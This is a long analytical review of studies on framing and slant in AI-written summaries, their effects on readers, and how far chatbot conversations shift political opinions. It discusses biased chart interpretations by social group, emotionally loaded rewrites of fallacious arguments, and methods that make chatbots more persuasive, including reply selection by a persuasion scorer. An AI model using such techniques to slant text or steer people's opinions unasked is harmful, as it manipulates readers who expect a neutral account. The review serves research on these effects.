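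Pastorino and Moosavi compared machine summaries with human summaries, not with the articles. If a BBC article described a growing scandal and the human summary left that description out, a machine summary that kept it would appear to have added a frame. Their results are therefore good evidence that large models choose a more interpretive sentence than the BBC's writers did, but weaker evidence that the interpretation was missing from the source.

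### One chart, two groups

Charts are harder than text to compare with a model's output, because a line on a graph has no wording. Rahman and colleagues instead compared two outputs for the same chart. They started with 17,415 charts from public sources, kept 820, and removed titles and labels that named a social group. They asked for two interpretations of each chart, changing only the group named in the prompt, for example from White to Black people. They made similar swaps for income, age, gender, religion and immigration status. GPT-4o's opposite verdicts on the same decline in youth unemployment came from one of these pairs.

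The researchers scored each pair of texts by masking the group names and using a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between the two lists is 0 when the texts mean the same thing. After reading 200 pairs, they judged that those more than 0.10 apart typically differed in substance, tone or framing, not just wording.

GPT-4o passed that mark in 74 percent of the race pairs and GPT-5 in 90 percent. Across 12 models and six attributes, only 8 of the 72 combinations met the researchers' standard for consistency. Claude 4 Sonnet's results were the most uneven. It wrote nearly the same text for White and Black people, with an average distance of 0.02, but the distance was 0.25 for Christians and Muslims.

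Rahman and colleagues do not report what happens when a model receives the identical prompt twice, so some of the distance in every pair could be random variation. But Claude's 0.02 for race includes any randomness on those charts, so its 0.25 for religion must come mainly from the names of the groups, unless its output was far more erratic on the religion prompts. GPT-4o scored between 0.14 and 0.18 on every attribute, and without a repeated prompt, nobody can tell how much of that is bias and how much is noise.

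The researchers also prompted the models for a "strong opinion" and a "polarized perspective" rather than a neutral description. A model has to pick a side under that prompt even if it has no clear leaning, so a small influence from the group name can reverse the slant of the whole paragraph. The experiment therefore shows that models vary their slant by social group without being told to, but not how often they would add a slant to a plain summary. Some differences may also be reasonable. A rise in internet use from a low level could mean more for poor households, which have fewer other ways to reach public services, than for rich ones.

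Distance does not show the direction of a difference, so Rahman and colleagues also asked the models which of two groups a chart probably represented. GPT-4o chose White over Black for 85 percent of charts with good news and 50 percent of those with bad news. It chose low-income people for 59 percent of the good charts and 87 percent of the bad ones. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern on income, choosing low-income people for 77 percent of good charts and 40 percent of bad ones, so models do not all share the same stereotype.

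The researchers say a model should decline to answer because the charts contain no evidence about groups, and they criticise models for almost never declining. But the prompt in their appendix offers only the two groups as options and gives "A" as the sample answer. The shift in answers between good and bad charts is better evidence, because the prompt was the same for both.

They then tried to remove the differences in four steps. A program replaces the group's name with a placeholder. A model extracts the facts from the chart without knowing the group. It writes a text for each of two groups from those shared facts. Finally, a program compares the texts for stance, meaning and sentiment, and if they differ too much, a model rewrites them. With this method, the share of GPT-4o's race pairs above the 0.10 mark fell from 74 to 17 percent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also ran the method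 without the rewriting step:

| Attribute | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Full method | Method without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 85.0% | 3.3% | 32.5% |
| Income | 87.2% | 0.7% | 41.5% |
| Age | 20.6% | 3.5% | 33.2% |
| Gender | 24.1% | 4.1% | 42.3% |
| Religion | 93.0% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Immigration status | 88.0% | 4.0% | 19.6% |

The middle column makes the method look more effective than it is, because the rewriting prompt tells the model to minimise differences in wording between the two texts, which is what the researchers then measure. The last column is a fairer test. Hiding the group while the model read the chart removed most of the difference for religion and immigration status, and more than half for race and income. For age and gender, where Gemini was already fairly consistent, the paired texts differed more than they did without the method.

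Even after the full treatment, Rahman and colleagues found pairs of texts that used the same facts but differed in tone, emphasis or implied severity. The method also does not correct any slant that both texts share. If a model described a small dip as a disaster in both texts, the pair would score as perfectly consistent.

### Labels, judges and human baselines

People who label framing have to decide whether a word such as "scandal" reports a fact or imposes a view, and reasonable people will disagree. A yes-or-no label hides that disagreement. A peer reviewer told Alessa and colleagues that a single label for a review that is half praise and half complaint has the same problem.

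Another reviewer objected to using one language model to judge others, and compared it to proofreading one's own writing. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had picked a different and stronger model than those under test. That reduces the risk that a model favours its own output, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If they all classify "hit by a growing scandal" as normal news writing, a model judge will miss the slant and the count will be too low. A judge that too readily labels fluent prose as slanted would raise the count. *Frame In, Frame Out* used only OpenAI models as jurors, and some of the systems it tested also came from OpenAI. The experts' labels provide some protection there, but the 320 labels average about 12 for each of the 27 systems, too few to detect a jury that undercounts framing in one system's output.

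The same reviewer complained that the study had no human summaries for comparison, so its rates might be no worse than what people produce. Alessa and colleagues answered that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option, and that the useful question is whether the models' rates are acceptable. This answer is only half convincing, because a reader deciding whether to trust a machine summary of a debate would want to know if a journalist's would be better. But human writers are not a neutral standard, as their 53 percent on politics shows. Editors choose an angle on purpose, sometimes a good one, and a model that framed as often as the BBC could still choose worse frames.

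The area chair who weighed the reviewers' reports distinguished summaries of customer reviews from summaries of interviews. A summary of a customer's review should keep the customer's opinion, so a changed tone is arguably always a fault. But some of what people say in an interview matters more than the rest, so a summary that gave everything equal weight would be pointless. The rates for reviews are therefore easier to interpret as errors than the higher rates for interviews.

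A stronger study would have several people label sources, human summaries and machine summaries without knowing which was which. It would also collect several summaries of each source from every model, to distinguish a consistent slant from chance variation.

### Where unrequested framing may come from

Compression is the simplest explanation. A writer who reduces a mixed review to two sentences has to drop some of the praise or some of the complaints, and either choice can make the summary more positive or negative than the review. This can happen without any bias in the model. It also happens to people, which may partly explain why human writers frame so often. But compression can't explain why large models frame more than humans who write from the same articles. Pastorino and Moosavi also found that framed texts were longer, averaging 147 words compared with 83 for unframed ones, although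 the correlation between length and framing was weak, at 0.19. If lack of space were the main cause, shorter texts should have been framed more often.

Models also learn habits from their training text. News writers often lead with conflict and harm, while product descriptions tend to be cheerful. The results of Alessa and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. When models added a tone to a neutral interview, it was usually negative, and when they added one to a neutral review, it was usually positive. The drop in framing after extra training on BBC summaries is more direct evidence that training examples affect how models frame text. Associations between social groups and good or bad news could also come from training text, though none of these studies traced a slanted sentence back to specific examples.

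The remaining possible cause is post-training, which companies use to change a model's behaviour after its initial training. In a common form, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. This process should teach the model to interpret more if people prefer vivid or confident summaries, and make it blander if they prefer caution.

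*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training made summaries emotionally flatter. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news stories, and measured how widely the summaries' sentiment scores varied before and after preference training. They report that the variation fell by 30 to 40 percent, but their table shows falls of 12 to 65 percent, depending on the strength of the penalty. A simpler training method, which learns directly from the preferred and rejected answers, reduced the variation by 25 to 30 percent. Three people who rated 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained versions flatter.

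Their explanation is less convincing than their measurement. They attribute most of the flattening to the penalty for drifting, and summaries were indeed flatter when the penalty was stronger. But that penalty is supposed to keep a model close to its starting point, which here was the more emotional version, so a stronger penalty should have preserved emotion. Something else in the training may explain the flattening.

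The result agrees with the finding that models lose tone more often than they add it. It doesn't contradict the high framing rates of large models in *Frame In, Frame Out*, because a sentence can assign blame in unemotional language. Krasitskii and colleagues used only source texts with a clear emotional slant, so their experiment could detect lost emotion but had little chance of detecting emotion that a model added to a neutral text.

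## Experiments on readers of machine-framed text

Researchers test whether a slanted summary affects readers by giving people different versions of a text and comparing their answers. Most participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers who read each text once and answered questions straight away.

### One-sided summaries on a search page

Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one-sided summaries. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a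 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summary, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial. Benefit summaries raised the average rating by 0.38 points compared with the page that had no summary, and harm summaries lowered it by 0.40. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation.

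The summaries contained only information already on the page, so new facts can't explain the shift. The choice of which points to include could explain it, and so could repetition, because readers read one side's points twice. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also can't show whether the "AI" label mattered, because nobody read the same summary under a human name.

The average may understate the summary's effect on people who read it. Based on the published statistics, about 1,209 of the 1,608 participants rated its usefulness, and only those who said they had noticed and read it did so. If the summary had no effect on the rest, the shift among those who read it was about a third of a standard deviation.

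Harm summaries also shifted people's intentions and their views on policy, by 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations, while benefit summaries had no detectable effect on either. When Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds' effects directly, however, the difference was within the range of chance for every outcome, so the results don't show that warnings persuade better than reassurance. Readers found the harm summaries more useful but trusted them no more than the others.

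Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, by 0.17 standard deviations for harm summaries and 0.10 for benefit summaries, though the increase for benefit summaries was statistically uncertain. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. However, participants reported their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which may have influenced their answers.

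### Product reviews and misplaced credit

Alessa and colleagues followed their measurements of summaries with an experiment on 70 people, which found a much larger effect and made headlines. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, those who read a chatbot's summary said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original review. UC San Diego said this made customers 32 percent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62 percent.

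MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for extreme reframing, such as clearly negative reviews that became positive summaries. Among the four models they first tested, at most 4 percent of review summaries completely reversed the tone. The experiment therefore measures the damage from a badly distorted summary, and turning a complaint into praise is arguably closer to fabrication than to framing.

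In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more careful test with 278 Americans. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a baby's changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product they read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. After each step they rated their attitude and their likelihood of buying on five-point scales, so the researchers could see how much each source changed their ratings.

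The summaries were only partly machine-written, because the researchers took Amazon's real AI summaries and reversed the judgments by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. In the negative version for the camera, a fast autofocus became a slow one. The edits kept the topics the same but made the summaries more lopsided than Amazon's usually are.

On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points toward its own verdict. The average hides a large difference between good and bad news. The regression estimates of Wang and colleagues imply these shifts in attitude for a reader whose previous rating was average:

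| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A negative summary that came first had about five times the effect of a positive one. Part of this gap may arise because sellers write descriptions to make products attractive, so participants probably began with favourable ratings that had more room to fall than to rise.

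The researchers attribute the effect of order to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first impression. Yet the reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, which anchoring alone would not predict. A simpler explanation is that a short summary added little after four detailed reviews. When the sources disagreed, readers sided more with the reviews. In those cases, 46 percent of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, compared with 22.5 percent after they read the reviews.

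Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. In about 28 percent of cases they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, while the opposite mistake occurred in only about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. They also report that the summary had the larger effect in 27 to 28 percent of all cases. This figure and the earlier 28 percent can't describe the same set of cases, because readers would then have missed the summary's larger effect every time.

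Asking readers what they found helpful is also a flawed way to learn what influenced them. Suppose a reader sees a negative summary, lowers a rating by two points, and then finds the same faults described in the reviews. The rating doesn't change again, so the whole change counts as the summary's effect. The reader may still reasonably call the reviews more helpful, because they supplied the evidence that the summary was right. Cases like this could explain some of readers' apparent lack of self-knowledge. Even so, people's stated distrust of AI is not reliable protection, since participants who preferred human reviews still changed their ratings after reading a summary.

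### Accurate history with a political slant

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested subtler framing on subjects with higher stakes than product reviews. They gave 1,912 Americans accurate accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read text from Wikipedia, a default GPT-4o summary, or a summary written after the researchers had given the model liberal or conservative opinions drawn from survey data.

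Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Compared with Wikipedia's readers, readers of the liberal version were 0.28 standard deviations more liberal, and readers of the conservative version were 0.13 more conservative. The default summary, produced without instructions to lean either way, moved opinions 0.14 standard deviations in the liberal direction.

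The default effect was 0.1 points on the five-point scale, from 3.47 to 3.57. Shu and colleagues describe this as a change from a moderate stance to one that leans somewhat liberal, which makes it sound larger than it was, since the averages merely fall on either side of 3.5.

The effect of the default summary is also the least certain of the three. The researchers could not detect it in liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect in any group. It is hard to see how a summary could affect the whole sample without affecting any part of it. The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

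In the experiment, GPT-4o's account led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia's did. Wikipedia's account was not necessarily neutral, so either could have been closer to a fair one. Both accounts were accurate, but they may also have included different facts.

### One chart under two titles

Unlike the experiments above, *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov, 2026) measured emotion. Episodic framing focuses on a particular event or person, while thematic framing describes a general pattern. The researchers showed 800 Americans the same bar charts of mass shooting incidents and deaths in the United States from 2001 to 2024.

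One group saw a thematic title, "949 people have died in mass shootings since 2001". Another saw an episodic title about the 19 children killed in Uvalde, Texas, with a label marking that shooting on the chart. A third group saw the thematic title with the same label, so that the researchers could separate the title's effect from the label's. People wrote all the text, so the experiment tests human-written framing of a kind that a model could also supply.

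Participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt on a nine-point scale before and after seeing the charts. Ratings fell by 1.28 points under the thematic title, 1.21 with the label added, and 1.77 under the episodic title about Uvalde. Most of the distress came from the subject, and the episodic title added about half a point. The label added nothing, perhaps because readers who don't remember what happened at Robb Elementary School wouldn't recognize the name.

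The Uvalde title also had a drawback for the communicator, because readers judged that version to be more in favour of gun control even though the data were identical. At least some of them noticed that the title leaned toward a policy, so readers may recognise emotional framing of this kind.

Average support for stricter gun laws ended at 4.06 out of 5 in both thematic groups and 4.11 in the episodic group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gun control was a hard test of persuasion because many Americans have settled views on it and average support was already high.

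Talkad Sukumar and colleagues did find an indirect path through emotion. They estimated how much the episodic title worsened people's feelings, and how strongly worse feelings were associated with support for gun control after adjusting for earlier views. Multiplying the two gives the part of any opinion change that could have come through emotion, which was 0.013 points on the five-point scale.

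Even that figure assumes that no other factor influences both feelings and opinions. The researchers randomly assigned the titles, but they could not randomly assign how people felt. People who care more about gun violence may both feel worse when they see the charts and express stronger support when asked a second time, without the feeling having caused the support. There is therefore strong evidence that the titles affected emotion, but the estimated effect of emotion on opinion is tiny and uncertain.

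### Emotional versions of bad arguments

Emotion could also work by making bad reasoning harder to recognise. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested this with short fallacious arguments from educational websites. They used five common fallacies:

- A faulty generalisation draws a conclusion about a whole group from a few cases.
- False causality treats one event as the cause of another without evidence.
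- An ad populum argument says that something is true or good because many people think so.
- An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of answering the claim.
- A circular claim supports its conclusion by restating it, as in "J.K. Rowling is a wonderful writer because she writes so well."

The researchers asked eight models to rewrite such arguments to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise, without changing the reasoning. The models used one of four techniques: adding a sentence with a personal story, adding a sentence that creates a mental image, making the wording more vivid, or making it more loaded. One model inserted "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically" into an argument that being overweight shortens people's lives because it is unhealthy.

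Before testing readers, Chen and colleagues had people check 200 of the rewritten arguments. The models had preserved the original reasoning in 89 percent of cases. The rate was lowest for vivid language, at 74 percent, so the researchers left it out of the main experiment.

They also report that the models raised emotional appeal in 94 percent of cases. Each case is a combination of one of 8 models and one of 4 techniques, not an individual argument. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the average rating for emotional appeal was higher than that of the original arguments. The raters agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2, but a second pair of raters reached a similar result, giving the new versions an average of 2.41 on a three-point scale and the originals 2.08.

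The models were much worse at producing a chosen emotion. Depending on the model, raters saw the intended emotion in only 21 to 50 percent of texts. The paper reports an overall mismatch of 74 percent, but the averages in its appendix imply about 64 percent. By either figure, asking one of these models for a frightening argument would usually produce one that people thought expressed another emotion or none. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that readers will feel the emotion named in a prompt.

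The main experiment used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions written by four of the models. Three people read each text. They picked the fallacy it contained, or "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated from 1 to 5 how convincing the argument was.

The readers became slightly worse at noticing that anything was wrong. They labelled about 91 percent of the originals as fallacious, compared with about 86 percent of the emotional versions. They also became worse at naming the type of fallacy, which the researchers measured with a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of the readers' labels for a type that are correct, with recall, the share of the real examples of that type that they find:

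F1 = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

If a set contains 40 ad populum arguments, and readers apply that label to 30 arguments and are right about 24, their precision is 24/30, or 0.8, and their recall is 24/40, or 0.6. Their F1 is 0.69, out of a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for each category, so that rare labels counted as much as common ones.

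Readers scored 0.563 on the originals and about 0.48 on the emotional versions. The paper reports a 14.5 percent drop, which is relative to the score on the originals and does not mean that readers misjudged an extra 14.5 percent of arguments. Readers scored lower than on the originals for all 12 combinations of model and technique. The lowest score was 0.380, for loaded words from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model.

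Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words may lower readers' scores by mixing emotion into the reasoning itself, whereas an added sentence leaves the original argument intact and easy to find. They offer this explanation because, across groups of texts, readers generally did better when a model had added more words. But length can't fully explain the results, since storytelling added the most words and had the lowest average score, 0.468, just under the 0.473 for loaded words.

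Some of the lower scores may reflect valid answers. A model that adds a personal anecdote to an ad populum argument may also have added a faulty generalisation. A reader who picks that label has spotted a real flaw, but the scoring counts it as an error. The checks on reasoning tested whether the original argument had survived, not whether the model had added a new fallacy.

The experiment also included no sound arguments. A reader who called every text fallacious would have scored perfectly at detecting flaws, and one who became more lenient toward all arguments would have seemed worse at detecting them. To distinguish poorer judgment from greater leniency, researchers would need to add emotion to sound arguments too and see whether readers also accepted more of those.

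### Confused but not convinced

Readers found the emotional versions only slightly more convincing than the originals, by 0.04 standard deviations. Loaded words made fallacies harder to classify but also made the arguments slightly less convincing, so readers can evidently find an argument unconvincing without being able to identify what is wrong with it.

The small increase is consistent with the other results. Readers who saw no fallacy in a text rated it about one standard deviation more convincing than readers who saw one, and emotional framing raised the share of texts judged free of fallacies by about 5 percentage points. If those extra texts gained a full standard deviation and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, close to the 0.04 that the researchers found. This calculation is rough, and the cause could run the other way, because people who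 already like a conclusion may not look for the flaw. But it suggests that emotion may have persuaded the few people who missed a flaw and had little effect on everyone else.

The weakness of the arguments limits what anyone can conclude from this. They came from teaching materials designed to illustrate bad reasoning, and 59 percent of all ratings were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all". A propagandist would use more plausible arguments. Emotional wording might help those arguments far more, or they might not need it.

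Because the models' texts so often failed to evoke the intended emotion, Chen and colleagues analysed the emotion each reader reported. Readers reported no emotion about half the time. The table gives F1 for each emotion and how convincing readers found the arguments, compared with the average for all texts.

| Emotion the reader felt | F1 | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 | About 0.3 standard deviations above average |
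| Anger | 0.501 | Slightly below average |
| Surprise | 0.464 | Close to average |
| Disgust | 0.461 | 0.11 below average |
| None | 0.437 | Close to average |
| Sadness | 0.337 | About 0.3 above average |
| Fear | 0.283 | About 0.3 above average |

Readers who felt fear or sadness were worse at identifying fallacies and more convinced, which fits the common worry about alarming messages. Readers who felt enjoyment were also more convinced, but they identified fallacies at least as well as readers who felt nothing. Angry readers, by contrast, were less convinced than unemotional ones and no worse at classifying the fallacy. A likely reason is that many of them were angry at the argument, not at its target.

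These findings are fragile correlations. Readers chose the labels themselves, so being convinced that a danger is real could have caused the fear rather than the reverse. Fear was the rarest label, and agreement on an emotion among readers of the same text was seldom much above chance. With 21 comparisons between pairs of feelings, about one would look significant even if emotion made no difference.

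Some models do seem to use the language of feelings that were associated with poorer judgment. In *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), twelve older models used more anxiety and sadness words when prompted for emotional arguments than for rational ones, but more anger words in the rational arguments. These results are word counts, and text with many anxiety words does not necessarily make readers anxious.

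### Real debates at higher and lower intensity

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used better arguments, many of them from the British and German parliaments. They collected 250 pairs in English or German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same issue, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the other. Readers who compared the rewrites with the originals rated their similarity in content at 4.5 out of 5.

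Participants compared each version of an argument with the other argument in the pair. They never compared the two versions directly, because that might have prompted them to answer from their beliefs about whether emotion ought to persuade. If someone preferred the emotional argument at first but not after GPT-4o had toned down the emotion, the emotion had apparently made it more persuasive.

The ranking did not change in 54 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary material, changes that favoured emotion outnumbered those against it by about 8 percentage points. In arguments from an English online debate portal, changes for and against emotion were equal, at about 18 percent each. In a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, emotion hurt in 30 percent of comparisons and helped in 14 percent. Chen and Eger suggest that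 those topics call for factual evidence.

That explanation is plausible, but the scoring allows another. Any later change of ranking counts as a sign that emotion helps if the emotional argument won the first comparison, and as a sign that emotion hurts if it lost. Readers sometimes change their minds at random, which would make emotion look helpful where emotional arguments started ahead and harmful where they started behind. The differences between the sources may therefore partly reflect which arguments were stronger to begin with.

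The finding that rankings stayed the same in over half of cases has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real effects of emotion. A ranking records only which argument is ahead, so emotion could have made an argument noticeably more convincing without moving it past its rival. The finding does show that a more emotional rewrite doesn't reliably beat a calmer one, and it is consistent with the very small average effect on the fallacious arguments.

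### From a single reading to a habit

In these experiments, framing most clearly affected readers' feelings and their ratings of things they had little reason to hold firm opinions about, such as a changing table or raw milk. It affected support for gun laws much less. The comparison is loose because the texts differed as well as the subjects, but this pattern would explain why a slanted summary can shift first impressions of a new issue while an upsetting title barely changes views on an old dispute.

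Paid participants also read under unusual conditions. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues made people stay on the charts for at least 15 seconds, whereas somebody scrolling through a news feed can ignore them. That should make the experiments overstate the effect of a typical message. However, participants in the product experiment had to read the customer reviews, which often corrected a misleading summary. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in Google's results are less likely to click on the links, so fewer people see the correction outside the laboratory.

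These experiments show that machine-written text can produce framing effects, which is enough to cause concern when a model writes millions of summaries. None of them compared a machine's framing with the same framing by a skilled human writer, so they don't show that machine framing is more persuasive than a person's. Nor did any compare readers' responses to the same slanted text when attributed to an assistant versus a campaign.

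The biggest gap is time. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects are modest but "could compound" if somebody often asks chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how much of each shift survives until the next one. Suppose that every reading adds a shift *e* in the same direction, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next reading comes. After many readings, the total levels off at

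*e* / (1 − *r*)

For the default history summary, *e* was 0.14 standard deviations. If half the shift survives between readings, the total never exceeds 0.28, about the effect of one deliberately liberal summary. If nine-tenths survives, the total approaches 1.4, a very large change of opinion. The formula may overstate how much the effect compounds, because people may respond less to a slant they have met many times, and other sources may push them the other way. All of these experiments measured opinions within the same session, so they provide no estimate of *r*.

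## Experiments on how far AI messages move opinions

Researchers have also told models to change people's minds and measured the result. One conversation can shift an opinion by a third of a standard deviation, while eight weeks of hidden argument in an everyday assistant shifted opinions by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Much of the dispute about automated persuasion is over which of these numbers is closer to the effect in real life.

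### From articles to conversations

Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, ran an early test with GPT-3, a long-obsolete OpenAI model. They took six articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. Of the Americans who read a GPT-3 article, 43.5 percent agreed with its main claim, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group. The original propaganda was only slightly more persuasive, and GPT-3's articles were equally persuasive when a person edited the prompts and picked the best articles.

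*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, including the GPT-3 experiment, with a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The studies ranged from short GPT-3 messages to live conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The model, format and topic together accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies, but none had a clear effect alone, and an analysis of only 12 results can easily produce spurious patterns.

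Conversations later proved more persuasive than articles. The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, many of whom took part more than once. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

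A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.94. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message was worth 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. In both cases, talking was about half as persuasive again as reading. (The paper gives the first gain as 41 percent, but 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1.)

A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. This gives a first estimate of *r*, the fraction of a shift in opinion that remains until the next message. If *r* is 0.4 and someone has one such conversation a month, the total shift levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation.

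### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. The gains were very unequal:

| Change | Gain in points | Shift without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
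| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in their post-training, which OpenAI had not designed for persuasion, as far as outsiders know. An ordinary product update therefore increased the model's persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

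The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which is good evidence that feedback can improve messages if it measures opinion change and not clicks. Training models only to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain. Olejnik's automated propaganda factory also pairs a writer with a scorer, but its scorer was not trained on measurements of real opinion.

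The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or point out that similar people already agreed. The "deep canvassing" instruction was to draw out the person's own views before arguing. Another was to use techniques from parliamentary debates, and the last let the model choose among all of these strategies.

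Facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The second-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points. Storytelling was less effective than facts, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than using no strategy.

The experiment shows that a propagandist who wants a chatbot to change minds on policy would do better to ask it for evidence than for stories. This agrees with the tiny effect that emotional wording had on how convincing readers found single texts. The experiment does not show that information persuades and emotion does not, though it is sometimes read that way, because none of the eight instructions asked for fear or anger. People may also discount a machine's stories and sympathy more than a friend's, a possibility the researchers raise. And a chatbot that lists only the facts on its own side is still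 framing the issue, as the alarming burglary story did.

Using personal information made the messages only slightly more persuasive. In different experiments, the researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, sometimes along with age, gender, education, party and other details. They also trained the scoring model on such data. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, or about 5 percent of the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. A campaign would therefore do nearly as well with one good general argument as with arguments tailored to each kind of reader.

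However, both chatbots in the comparison, with or without a profile, could respond to people's objections as soon as they typed them. A profile may therefore add more to a leaflet than to a conversation. The researchers also assigned issues at random, whereas a campaign can choose which issue to raise with each voter and whom to leave alone. The experiment provides little evidence about the value of those choices.

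### Whether the number of claims is the cause

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

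Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they can conclude that telling a model to use facts made it more persuasive. The correlation does not establish that the claims themselves caused this, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also write longer, more confident or better organised replies, and any of those could matter.

In the open-weight models, the draft-choosing method added 1.15 claims to the average conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 points, but it rose by 2.3 points. Unless the extra claims were far more effective than usual, most of the gain came from some other feature of the drafts the scoring model chose.

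More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, meaning above 50 out of 100. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also examined the 500 conversations whose settings were expected to be the most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, were false or doubtful. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were false or doubtful.

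False claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its inaccuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. That increase is too small to be a strong test, but across all the conditions, too, inaccurate claims did not add persuasion beyond what the total number of claims predicted. A model pushed to produce more facts probably runs out of good ones. If so, a persuader that had enough true claims could use them in place of the false ones and be almost as persuasive.

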